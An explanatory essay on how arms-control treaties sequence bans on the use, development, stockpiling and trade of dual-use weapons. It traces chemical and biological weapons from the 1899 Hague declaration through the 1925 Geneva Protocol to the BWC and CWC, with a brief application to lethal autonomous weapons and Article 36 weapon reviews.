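# The order of bans on use, development, stockpiling and trade in arms control for dual-use technologies, and its application to military AI

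## What an arms-control ban can forbid

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they make, keep, trade and use. Many of the best-known agreements are bans. A use ban forbids employing a weapon but by itself leaves making and keeping it lawful. A possession ban forbids developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling it. States have imposed the two in different orders. They banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 and its possession only in the 1990s. They have restricted the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have never accepted a ban on their use.

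The same choice has come up with military AI. In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which are, broadly, weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. The negotiators had dropped a paragraph on manufacture but kept limits on use.

Much of the difficulty in choosing what to ban comes from dual-use technology, which means technologies, materials or skills with both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol is a standard example. Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances, lists it as a solvent for textile dyes, an ingredient of ball-point ink, an intermediate in making rubbery polymers, and a precursor of mustard gas.

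### A weapon's life, stage by stage

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 covers more of these stages than most treaties. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or engage in military preparations to use them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations* has the full list.

Research is not among the activities an arms-control ban can forbid. A ban on research would have to forbid the study of certain questions, and an outsider would see only chemists at work. Someone studying how thiodiglycol reacts may be trying to make a better dye, a better gas mask or a weapon, and the laboratory work could look the same for a long time.

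It is hard to define where development, the work of turning knowledge into a weapon design, begins and ends. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union, did not restrict research. According to the State Department's summary, it prohibited developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began a large missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and lawyers disagreed about how far the work could legally go. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper defending the programme, describes one reading that allowed work up to field testing and another that allowed it up to deployment. Under the looser reading, the ban on development added almost nothing to the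 ban on deployment.

With mustard gas, development would include designing a shell and working out how the agent spreads. An outsider might notice odd purchases or a budget line, but neither would prove much. A ban on development also risks prohibiting defensive work, because people who build gas masks and alarms need real agent to test them. The CWC allows such work. According to *Controlled Chemicals*, a page by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, each state may hold up to one tonne in total of the most tightly restricted chemicals for protective, medical and similar purposes.

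Testing is often the first stage that people outside a programme can see. The two parties to the 1972 treaty monitored each other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites and radars, and promised not to interfere with them. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev set a demanding standard for such arrangements, which is that compliance is verified when one can reliably detect non-compliance. A ban on missile flights can come close to meeting that standard, but a ban on testing mustard gas in a sealed chamber cannot, though it would place little burden on civilians. Where civilian and military tests look alike, as with rockets, a testing ban is easier to monitor but harder to word.

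A ban on production has to account for civilian uses of the same chemicals. A plant that makes thiodiglycol for pen ink does the same chemistry as one that makes it for mustard gas, and PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that owners can convert some civilian equipment to weapons work. A treaty that banned only finished mustard gas would let a state stockpile the precursors, while one that banned thiodiglycol outright would close part of the dye trade. The negotiators of the CWC avoided both problems by banning chemicals according to their intended purpose (the general purpose criterion) and monitoring the most worrying ones.

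The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules, whose criteria appear in OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018). Schedule 1 is for agents with little or no peaceful use, such as mustard gas. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Thiodiglycol, a precursor with real but smaller commercial uses, is in Schedule 2.

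FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty's inspection rules, sets out what this means for a factory. A state must declare any plant site where a plant made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in any of the previous three years, or expects to do so in the next year. The declaration gives the owner, location, quantities and purposes, including the types of product. Sites above ten tonnes are open to inspection. Inspectors check that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that output matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to weapons. They give at least 48 hours' notice, stay no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit, and inspect each site at most twice a year.

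These visits are cooperative. OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* explains that the teams verify declarations rather than investigate. A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the other state may not refuse.

The rules mostly do not cover finished ink, because the annex generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical. The Walloon government's *Schedule 2 products*, a guide for Belgian firms, sets the limit at 30 per cent for the part of the schedule that includes thiodiglycol. Chemical plants and bulk users are still covered, and the UK government (2025) tells firms that electronic declarations become mandatory at the one-tonne threshold. The rules also cover plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, and the OPCW reports that states have declared thousands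 of these sites.

A ban on stockpiling has to distinguish between stores that look alike, since a drum of thiodiglycol looks the same at an ink-maker's as in an arsenal. States can also keep a weapon in pieces. In a binary munition, the shell holds one non-lethal chemical and crews insert a second shortly before firing. OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats each component as a chemical weapon, whether or not anyone has assembled it. When a substance has legitimate uses, quantity is often the best clue to whether it is meant for weapons, since a state may hold only a type and amount that fit its peaceful purpose.

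Transfer, meaning selling, giving or passing on a weapon or its ingredients, is easier to track because a shipment leaves records on both sides of a border. Exporting and importing states must both report their trade in thiodiglycol. Their figures do not always match, partly because states had no common understanding of "import" and "export". According to the World Trade Organization, the parties adopted a working definition in 2008. The restrictions on transfer burden civilian buyers in countries outside the treaty, because parties may not sell them Schedule 2 chemicals.

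At deployment, armed forces issue the weapon to units and train crews to fire it. By then the thiodiglycol has become mustard gas in a shell, and civilian industry is no longer involved. An outsider may see guarded depots and exercises in protective suits, but an army that expects only to defend itself against gas also trains in suits.

Use is the hardest stage to hide. Mustard gas blisters the skin, injures the eyes and lungs and can persist for days, so an attack leaves victims, doctors who treated them and contaminated soil as evidence, even if the attacker's identity remains in dispute. A use ban also doesn't need to define, exempt, count or inspect anything in the ink trade, because making ink doesn't involve using mustard gas against an enemy. A use ban can leave civilian activity alone even when the civilian product is itself the weapon. Police forces may keep tear gas for law enforcement,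 and the CWC forbids only its use as a method of warfare, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes. The drawback of a use ban is that a state can stockpile the weapon and still comply fully until the day it attacks.

### The law of war and the law of disarmament

Bans on use come largely from international humanitarian law (IHL), and bans on possession largely from disarmament law. IHL governs how armed forces fight, including whom and what they may attack. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2006, describes it as rules that apply during armed conflict, protect people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting, and regulate the means and methods of warfare. Disarmament law governs what states may own, in peace and in war.

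*Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, traces international humanitarian law (IHL) and disarmament to different motives. IHL's weapons rules began with concern for soldiers' suffering. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams because they made wounds needlessly worse. States banned poisoned weapons and expanding bullets at The Hague in 1899, and the 1925 ban on gas continued this tradition. Disarmament after 1945 started with atomic weapons, and security and strategic interests drove it more than humanitarian concern did.

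IHL conferences and disarmament talks also differed in how states took decisions, with lasting effects. IHL conferences mostly decided by majority. A great power could stay out, but the treaty bound everyone else, and over time its rules could become customary law that bound the outsiders too. Disarmament talks depended on agreement among the great powers. Their main forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, has 65 members and works by consensus, and it has stagnated since the mid-1990s.

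The traditions of international humanitarian law (IHL) and disarmament overlap. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), for example, bans use and possession in one article. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states also negotiate on autonomous weapons, combines the traditions most awkwardly. Its protocols regulate specific weapons with IHL-style rules, but states adopt them by consensus, as in disarmament, so a single determined state can hold up a limit on use that a majority would once have passed.

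### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is an IHL rule that applies whenever a state studies, develops, buys or brings into service a new weapon or a new way of fighting. At each stage, the state must determine whether employing the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break international law, according to the text reproduced in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The duty begins when the state starts to study a weapon, before it develops one, but the legal test concerns the weapon's use.

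*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) says reviewers should first ask whether any rule specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon, and then whether it breaks general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They should judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, not by possible misuse. A new mustard-gas shell would fail on the first question. A purchase of thiodiglycol for printing banknotes would not be reviewed at all, because thiodiglycol is not a weapon.

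Many reviews approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. Tests show that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Instead of rejecting the vehicle, the reviewer can pass these limits on to commanders. The review takes place during development but restricts use, and the state may go on building the vehicle.

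There is no agreement on when a state must repeat the review. Buchan would require a new one only after a material change, such as turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks an enemy's. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The two approaches could lead to very different amounts of scrutiny for a system that keeps learning after delivery. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on what should trigger a new review.

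Article 36 is a weak restraint on weapons development. More than 170 states are bound by the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The United States, which is not a party, reviews new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review was rigorous or even took place.

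### Two senses of sequencing

Sequencing is the order in which states prohibit these acts, either across successive treaties or in stages within one treaty. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas and germ weapons, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 later banned their development, production and stockpiling, according to *Geneva Protocol* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group. The CWC, by contrast, introduced one of its own bans in stages. Its ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the convention took effect three years after the convention itself. Until then, the annex that FAS reproduces required sellers to obtain a certificate from the receiving state that named the end user and ruled out weapons use and resale.

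Those three years were planned, and so was the destruction of existing stockpiles. The convention's section on the *Order of destruction* divides declared weapons into categories and follows a "principle of levelling out", so that no party's security suffers during the destruction. The CCW was planned more loosely. Its drafters allowed later conferences to add protocols but did not specify their subjects, and states used the clause fifteen years later to ban blinding lasers.

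Other orders emerged because another effort had failed. The 1925 conference met to supervise the international arms trade. Its main product, a convention on that trade, never entered into force, but a separate document banning the use of gas did. Similarly, CCW talks in the 1990s required consensus and produced only tighter restrictions on landmines, so Canada opened separate talks that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

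When a narrow rule is followed by a wider one, the order may be planned or accidental. The treaty text usually shows which, because a planned sequence needs a date, a trigger or a promise to negotiate the next step. The Geneva Protocol has no such clause on production or stockpiles, and the conventions that dealt with them came 47 and 68 years later.

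## Banning use first: poison gas and the 1925 Geneva Protocol

States first restricted gas as a weapon before any army had used it on a large scale. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, twenty-six governments failed to agree on limits to their armaments, but most of them signed a declaration on gas. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the ICRC, covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It binds the parties only in wars among themselves, and it stops applying once a non-party joins either side.

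The United States refused to sign the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases. Its naval delegate argued that nobody had yet tested such weapons and that they might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a history of the negotiations on gas. Britain stayed out because the Americans did, but acceded in 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907).

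On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, so the attack fell outside its wording. So did some irritant shells that Germany had fired earlier, because they also contained shrapnel or explosive. Later in the war both sides fired shells that the declaration plainly forbade, and the American entry in 1917 ended any legal force it still had. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* puts the war's toll from gas at more than 100,000 deaths and more than a million casualties.

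The loophole gave Germany an argument, but better drafting might not have saved the ban. The same conference had also prohibited poison and poisoned weapons, without mentioning projectiles. According to Zanders, the delegates saw poison as a natural substance from a primitive past and gas as a product of modern chemistry, so gas fell outside the older rule on poison.

### From an export ban to a use ban

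After the war the victors banned possession of chemical weapons, but only for the losers. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to possess, make or import them, while the Allies continued their own programmes. When Britain raised the subject at the League of Nations in 1920, the League's commission of military officers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. The officers thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and they ruled out a ban on laboratory research.

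At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts from the five main powers proposed to ban the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Its members argued that no state would dare rely on a promise that an unscrupulous enemy might break. They added that ordinary explosives also give off poisonous fumes, so the first battle would produce accusations of cheating, and that industry needed several of the gases. The American delegation rejected this advice, some of which came from its own experts, after hearing from a panel that President Harding had chosen to represent the public. The five powers then signed a treaty banning the use of gas, but it never took effect because France objected to its restrictions on submarine warfare and did not ratify it.

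Gas came up again in May 1925, at a League conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed that states stop exporting gases intended for war. He pointed out two difficulties with this. Someone would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and states with a chemical industry could keep arming themselves with gas while other states had none.

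States without such an industry took up the point about inequality. The Brazilian delegate wanted a second convention, on the manufacture of arms, to go with the export ban. The Turkish delegate, Mehmed Tevfik Bey, argued that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import what they needed. He also argued that a country attacked with gas should be free to use it in reply. Many European governments agreed that a near-monopoly was the greater danger. According to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), several of them believed that selling chemicals, technology and whole factories to weaker states was good for their own security.

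Britain's military delegate, Colonel Lowe, also opposed the ban. In a telegram to the War Office, he argued that it would not affect the eventual use of gas, would put non-producers at a disadvantage, and would expose them to unscrupulous enemies (Qatar Digital Library, *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'*, 1925). He added that it would interfere with legitimate commerce and stretch the convention too far.

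The conference's military committee then tried to separate war chemicals from commercial ones and could not. It drew on the opinions of scientists, which The Trench quotes. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to weapons work almost overnight. The French delegate, Colonel Réquin, thought a treaty might at best ban the export of certain shells filled with chemicals, but never the export of the chemicals themselves.

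Legal disagreement was also an obstacle. The draft convention allowed governments to license exports of arms as long as international law did not prohibit their use, but the lawyers could not agree on whether it prohibited the use of gas. The Washington treaty was not in force, and the Versailles clause had been written for Germany. On 26 May the Italian delegate, General de Marinis, told the military committee that an export ban mattered far less than a promise by all states not to use gas. The committee's members had no instructions to negotiate such a promise, so they recommended a special conference to do so.

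The Swiss delegation objected to the delay. On 5 June its delegate, Colonel Lohner, urged the conference to recognise that international law already prohibited gas warfare. Burton proposed putting the wording of the Washington treaty in a separate document, open to every state. He added that President Coolidge would call a special conference if this one could not act. This offer was partly tactical. In a telegram to Burton, published as *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)*, Kellogg stressed the importance of keeping the initiative in American hands. Kellogg himself had suggested something much weaker, a resolution expressing the hope that states would try to stop exports. NTI credits France with the idea of a protocol, but in the minutes that Zanders follows, Switzerland and the United States play the leading parts.

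Poland proposed the ban on germ warfare. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski had asked early in the conference that any rule on chemical weapons also apply to bacteriological ones, but the drafters left them out of the draft protocol. On 8 June Sosnkowski warned that germ weapons were cheap, easy to make in secret and impossible to confine to a battlefield. Burton had no instructions on germ weapons and accepted the amendment immediately.

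Zanders links the Polish proposal to fear of the Soviet Union, which did not attend the conference, and to the epidemics of typhus, cholera and influenza that had recently struck Poland. The historian Andrzej Krajewski writes that Polish intelligence about a Soviet germ programme persuaded the Americans, but nobody has established what that intelligence contained. Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925.

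The Trench concludes that states could not legally restrict any other activity involving a weapon until they had banned its use everywhere. This goes too far as a general rule, since the Versailles Treaty had already banned Germany from making gas. It is more convincing for treaties that states negotiate freely, because states without the weapon can refuse to give up access to it while others remain free to use it.

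### A promise not to strike first

The Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties agree to be bound "as between themselves", so Zanders describes it as a contract. If one party used gas, its victim could respond with gas. Parties also had no obligations under it to states that had not joined, or to colonial peoples and insurgents.

Many governments wrote this understanding into reservations when they joined. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. NTI's list of parties includes more than thirty states with a reservation of this kind, among them Britain, the Soviet Union and Iraq. For these states, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the banned weapons first. The Netherlands, and later the United States, kept the right to respond to gas attacks with gas but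 gave up any right to use germ weapons against another party. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico entered no reservations.

The Protocol had no inspectors and no penalties, so stockpiles helped support the promise not to use gas. A government that doubted its neighbour's word could lawfully keep gas shells, train crews to fire them and threaten to retaliate. The threat of retaliation partly addressed the concern of the Washington experts, who had said that no state would dare depend on an enemy's promise.

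Because the same shells could be used in a first strike, each state also had reason to keep up with its neighbours. According to The Trench, the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme peaked on the eve of the Second World War. Zanders argues that the Protocol nevertheless weakened such programmes, because governments found it increasingly hard to justify spending on weapons they had promised not to use first. If so, the effect took decades to appear. Zanders (2026), in a book chapter also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the possession bans of 1972 and 1993.

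### Where the ban failed

European armies kept using gas after 1918 against opponents who could not retaliate with it, and the Protocol did not end this practice. British forces used gas against the Bolsheviks in 1919, and Spain used it against rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927.

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935, the year Italy invaded it. From December 1935, Italian aircraft bombed and sprayed Ethiopian troops and villages with mustard gas. The Ethiopians had no gas and almost no protection against it. A Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to chemical weapons. Italy called the attacks reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, although the Protocol has no exception for reprisals against other kinds of wrongdoing. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion but lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

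Japan used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas in China between 1937 and 1945. Chinese sources estimate about 2,000 attacks and tens of thousands of casualties. Japanese units also spread plague, including at Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. Japan had signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970. Zanders's statement that no party has broken the ban on germ warfare therefore excludes the best-known germ attacks of the century, because Japan was not yet a party.

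Armies in Europe almost never used gas on the battlefield during the Second World War. There were a few local incidents, and Soviet accounts describe German troops gassing soldiers who held out in the Adzhimushkay quarries in Crimea in 1942. The war's worst mustard-gas disaster in western Europe happened in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first. More than 600 people in Allied military care suffered mustard injuries, and over 80 of them died. The number of civilian victims is unknown.

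Egypt, which had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1928, used gas between 1963 and 1967 while fighting for the republican side in Yemen's civil war. An attack on the village of Kitaf in January 1967 killed more than a hundred people, and common estimates of the total killed by gas are about 1,400 or 1,500. Egypt denied the attacks. The Protocol was a contract between states, so it gave the villagers little protection, because Yemen had not joined it and they were on the royalist side of a civil war.

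The Protocol covered the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, since both countries were parties. Iraq's reservation allowed it to use gas only if its enemy did so first. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and added nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles. In March 1984, United Nations investigators confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. The CIA estimated in 1991 that Iran had suffered more than 50,000 casualties from Iraqi chemical weapons.

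On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, with poison gas, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people. According to NTI, a conference in Paris responded to the war in January 1989 by reaffirming the Protocol and urging more states to join. Zanders writes that the understanding that the ban also covers internal wars emerged after that conference. The war also led the United Nations to set up a mechanism for its Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical attacks, which the Protocol had lacked for more than sixty years.

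### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The usual explanation for restraint in Europe is fear of retaliation. Britain and Germany both had gas and cities within range of enemy bombers. In May 1942 Churchill threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and in June 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent, but its leaders did not know that the Allies had none. Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed German production, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too.

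Japan's conduct supports the view that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas. Its army used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops, who could not respond in kind, but hardly used it against the Americans, who could. Italy likewise used gas against Ethiopia, which could not respond in kind. But fear of retaliation does not explain why other limits collapsed. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities with explosives even though each could retaliate.

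Before 1939, governments had hoped to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Only the limit on gas survived the Second World War. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes this difference mainly to organisational culture, meaning the beliefs about how to fight that each armed service had built into its plans and training. Britain's air force believed in strategic bombing, and German submariners had trained to attack shipping, but no major service on either side had organised itself around gas. The German army considered it a poor fit for fast offensives, and commanders on both sides told their governments that they were not ready for a gas war.

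Legro's comparison suggests that the treaty was not enough by itself. The rules on submarine warfare were at least as clear as the Protocol, and many states had formally accepted them in 1936, but they broke down early in the war. British planning also supports him. In June 1940 Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, and the government prepared to do it even though this would have been first use against another party to the Protocol. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a serious study of gas attacks on Germany and dismissed moral objections. They advised against the attacks because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

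Richard Price, another political scientist, gives more weight to morality in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He asks why armies had neglected gas, and why governments that were already burning cities still treated its use as a separate threshold. He argues that decades of public condemnation, beginning with the 1899 declaration, had marked gas as an illegitimate weapon, which discouraged officers from investing in it and made leaders think of its first use as a distinct step. If so, fear of retaliation and lack of preparation were partly products of the taboo.

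American conduct in the Pacific is the strongest evidence for Price's argument. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States with gas. That May General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against Japanese troops who refused to surrender, but the United States never did. It was not even a party to the Protocol, though Roosevelt had called such weapons "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind", as quoted by NTI. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Americans had too little gas in the theatre for a large campaign and the war ended before they had to decide about invading Japan.

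It is much harder to believe that a moral taboo explains German restraint. The German government murdered hundreds of thousands of people at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, while withholding gas from the battlefield. A taboo also doesn't explain why Japan used gas against Chinese soldiers but not American ones. Fear of retaliation best explains which enemies armies were willing to gas. Legro's argument helps explain why states held back from using gas but not from bombing, and Price's may explain some of the neglect that Legro describes. The importance of retaliation is awkward for the Protocol, because it means that the ban on use worked best where both sides had kept the weapon.

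### Tear gas, herbicides and the American ratification

The Protocol's negotiators left open which gases it covered. The English text refers to "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which could include tear gas. The equally authentic French text uses *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other", which suggests that the ban covers only gases similar to the deadly ones. Britain said in 1930 that the ban covered tear gas.

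The question became urgent when American forces used tear gas and chemical herbicides in Vietnam. The United States was still not a party to the Protocol, although Roosevelt had said it would respect the rules. A Senate committee had approved the Protocol in the 1920s, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate never voted. In 1966 Hungary accused the United States at the United Nations of violating the Protocol. The United States replied that the Protocol did not apply to non-toxic gases and herbicides.

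NTI considers the merits of the dispute unclear. The negotiators could not have had chemical herbicides in mind, since nobody knew of them in 1925. American forces generally did not use herbicides or tear gas to kill directly, but soldiers could use tear gas to help other weapons kill, for instance by driving people out of shelter into gunfire.

In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that international law prohibited the use in war of all chemical and biological agents. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. Britain abstained. In 1970 its foreign secretary said that the Protocol covered older tear gases but not CS, the type in use in Vietnam, because CS was not harmful to humans. Japan, which ratified the Protocol that year, took the American view of both tear gas and herbicides.

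President Nixon announced in November 1969 that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. His administration did so in August 1970, with a reservation keeping the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and a statement that the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected that interpretation, and the Protocol was stalled for another four years.

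The Ford administration reached a compromise with the committee in 1974. The committee agreed not to contradict the administration's legal interpretation, and in return the administration renounced first use of herbicides and tear gas in war as national policy, with exceptions. Troops could still use herbicides on American bases and around their immediate perimeters. They could use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners or rescue a pilot behind enemy lines. Fred Iklé, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that a later president could legally widen these exceptions, though he thought the political consequences would make this extremely unlikely.

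The Senate unanimously approved the Protocol on 16 December 1974. Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975, together with the convention that banned the possession of biological weapons.

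## From a use ban to elimination: biological and chemical weapons

The 1925 Protocol banned states from using chemical and biological weapons but not from building them. The geneticist Lederberg (1972), in *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, argued that it had even encouraged some great powers to develop deadlier gases and stockpile more of them. Governments began negotiating on possession in 1969, starting with biological weapons, which armies valued least.

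### Why germs came before gas

Events in the late 1960s revived interest in the subject. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 nerve gas escaped from an army test site in Utah and killed about 6,000 sheep. The United Nations asked a group of experts to study chemical and biological weapons together, as the Protocol had treated them. Their report came out on 30 June 1969.

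Ten days later the British minister Fred Mulley tabled a draft treaty in Geneva that dealt only with biological weapons. Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, from the record of the British Parliament, includes Mulley's explanation that the draft would ban their use as well as their production and possession. In October another minister, Lord Chalfont, explained why the ban left out gas. According to Hansard (1969), Chalfont said that agreement on biological weapons would be easier because they were at an earlier stage of development and, as far as the government knew, nobody had used them in war. Chemical weapons raised complex problems of definition, and the draft only committed its parties to negotiate about chemical weapons. Chalfont was wrong about the history, since Japan had spread plague in China, but no major army had come to depend on biological weapons.

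The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They argued that banning biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look legitimate and undo what the Protocol had achieved. They also opposed any serious verification of compliance, such as inspections, because they held that each government was responsible for keeping its own promises. The Press' *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* (1970) reported that most non-aligned countries at the talks also favoured a single treaty.

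Britain and the United States replied that gas was a proven weapon and that a state could hide a militarily useful stockpile of nerve agent. An unverified ban would disarm countries where journalists and legislators could expose cheating, while closed societies kept their gas. A state could hide germ weapons just as easily, but Lederberg explains that the Western governments accepted this risk because nobody had tested such weapons realistically in the field and the governments wanted to stop an arms race before it began.

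President Nixon had meanwhile gone further than the British draft required. On 25 November 1969, when he announced that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate, he also renounced all biological weapons, even for retaliation, and promised to destroy the American stocks. The Army thought it could continue working on toxins, poisons that living things produce, because they are chemicals. But laboratories at the time made toxins by growing bacteria, so secret toxin work would have looked much like work on germ weapons. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970.

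The deadlock ended on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet delegation proposed a separate biological treaty. According to an American memo published by the US State Department, the Soviet ambassador had hinted earlier that this might happen once the United States ratified the 1925 Protocol. But the Soviet Union made its proposal almost four years before the Americans ratified. Lederberg found its motives obscure and thought the most likely was a wish for better relations with the West while China and the United States were drawing closer. Another possibility was that Soviet planners had come to value chemical weapons more and did not want to give them up.

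States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the ICRC's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*.

### A possession ban that leaves out use

In Article I of the BWC, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose kind and amount have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Other articles forbid transfer and require parties to destroy their existing stocks within nine months of the treaty's entry into force.

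The article does not mention use. Mulley's draft had banned it, but the Soviet Union refused to repeat a prohibition it said the Protocol already contained. The negotiators settled for a clause preserving the parties' obligations under the Protocol. Many of those parties had reserved the right to retaliate, so on paper some states could still lawfully use weapons they were banned from owning.

Lederberg called the omission a possible "mischievous loophole". A government might hold an agent for a peaceful purpose, suffer an attack and then retaliate with the agent, citing its reservation to the Protocol. The usual legal answer is that the agent would lose its peaceful justification once the government prepared to attack with it, so keeping it would break Article I before anyone used it. That answer is sound for a planned attack, but it depends on inferring a ban on use from words about possession.

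At the Biological Weapons Convention's Fourth Review Conference in 1996, Iran proposed adding use to the treaty's title and to Article I. South Africa instead argued in a working paper that use already violated the article. According to the United Nations' *Fourth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (1996), the conference reaffirmed in its final declaration that the parties consider the convention to prohibit use. It also took note of Iran's proposal and recommended that states consider it.

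The parties have never adopted the amendment. Under the convention's rules, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some parties might have had an explicit ban and others not. The BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II* records that the chairman reminded delegations during the conference of the need to protect the treaty's universality. An amendment could also have suggested that the convention had allowed use until then. The declaration avoided both problems and needed no ratification, though it left the treaty's wording unchanged. The ICRC now considers the ban on using biological weapons to be customary law, which binds all states and armed groups, including states that have not joined the treaty.

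### Banning a purpose instead of a list

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies the general purpose criterion instead of listing forbidden agents, so the same culture can be lawful in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies a similar test, under which a toxic chemical or its precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

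Epibatidine, a poison found in a frog from South and Central America, shows how the test works. Chemists began synthesising it in the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. A laboratory that makes a little epibatidine to study pain complies with both conventions, but it would break both by making the same amount to kill someone. Epibatidine can be a chemical weapon even though the CWC's schedules do not list it.

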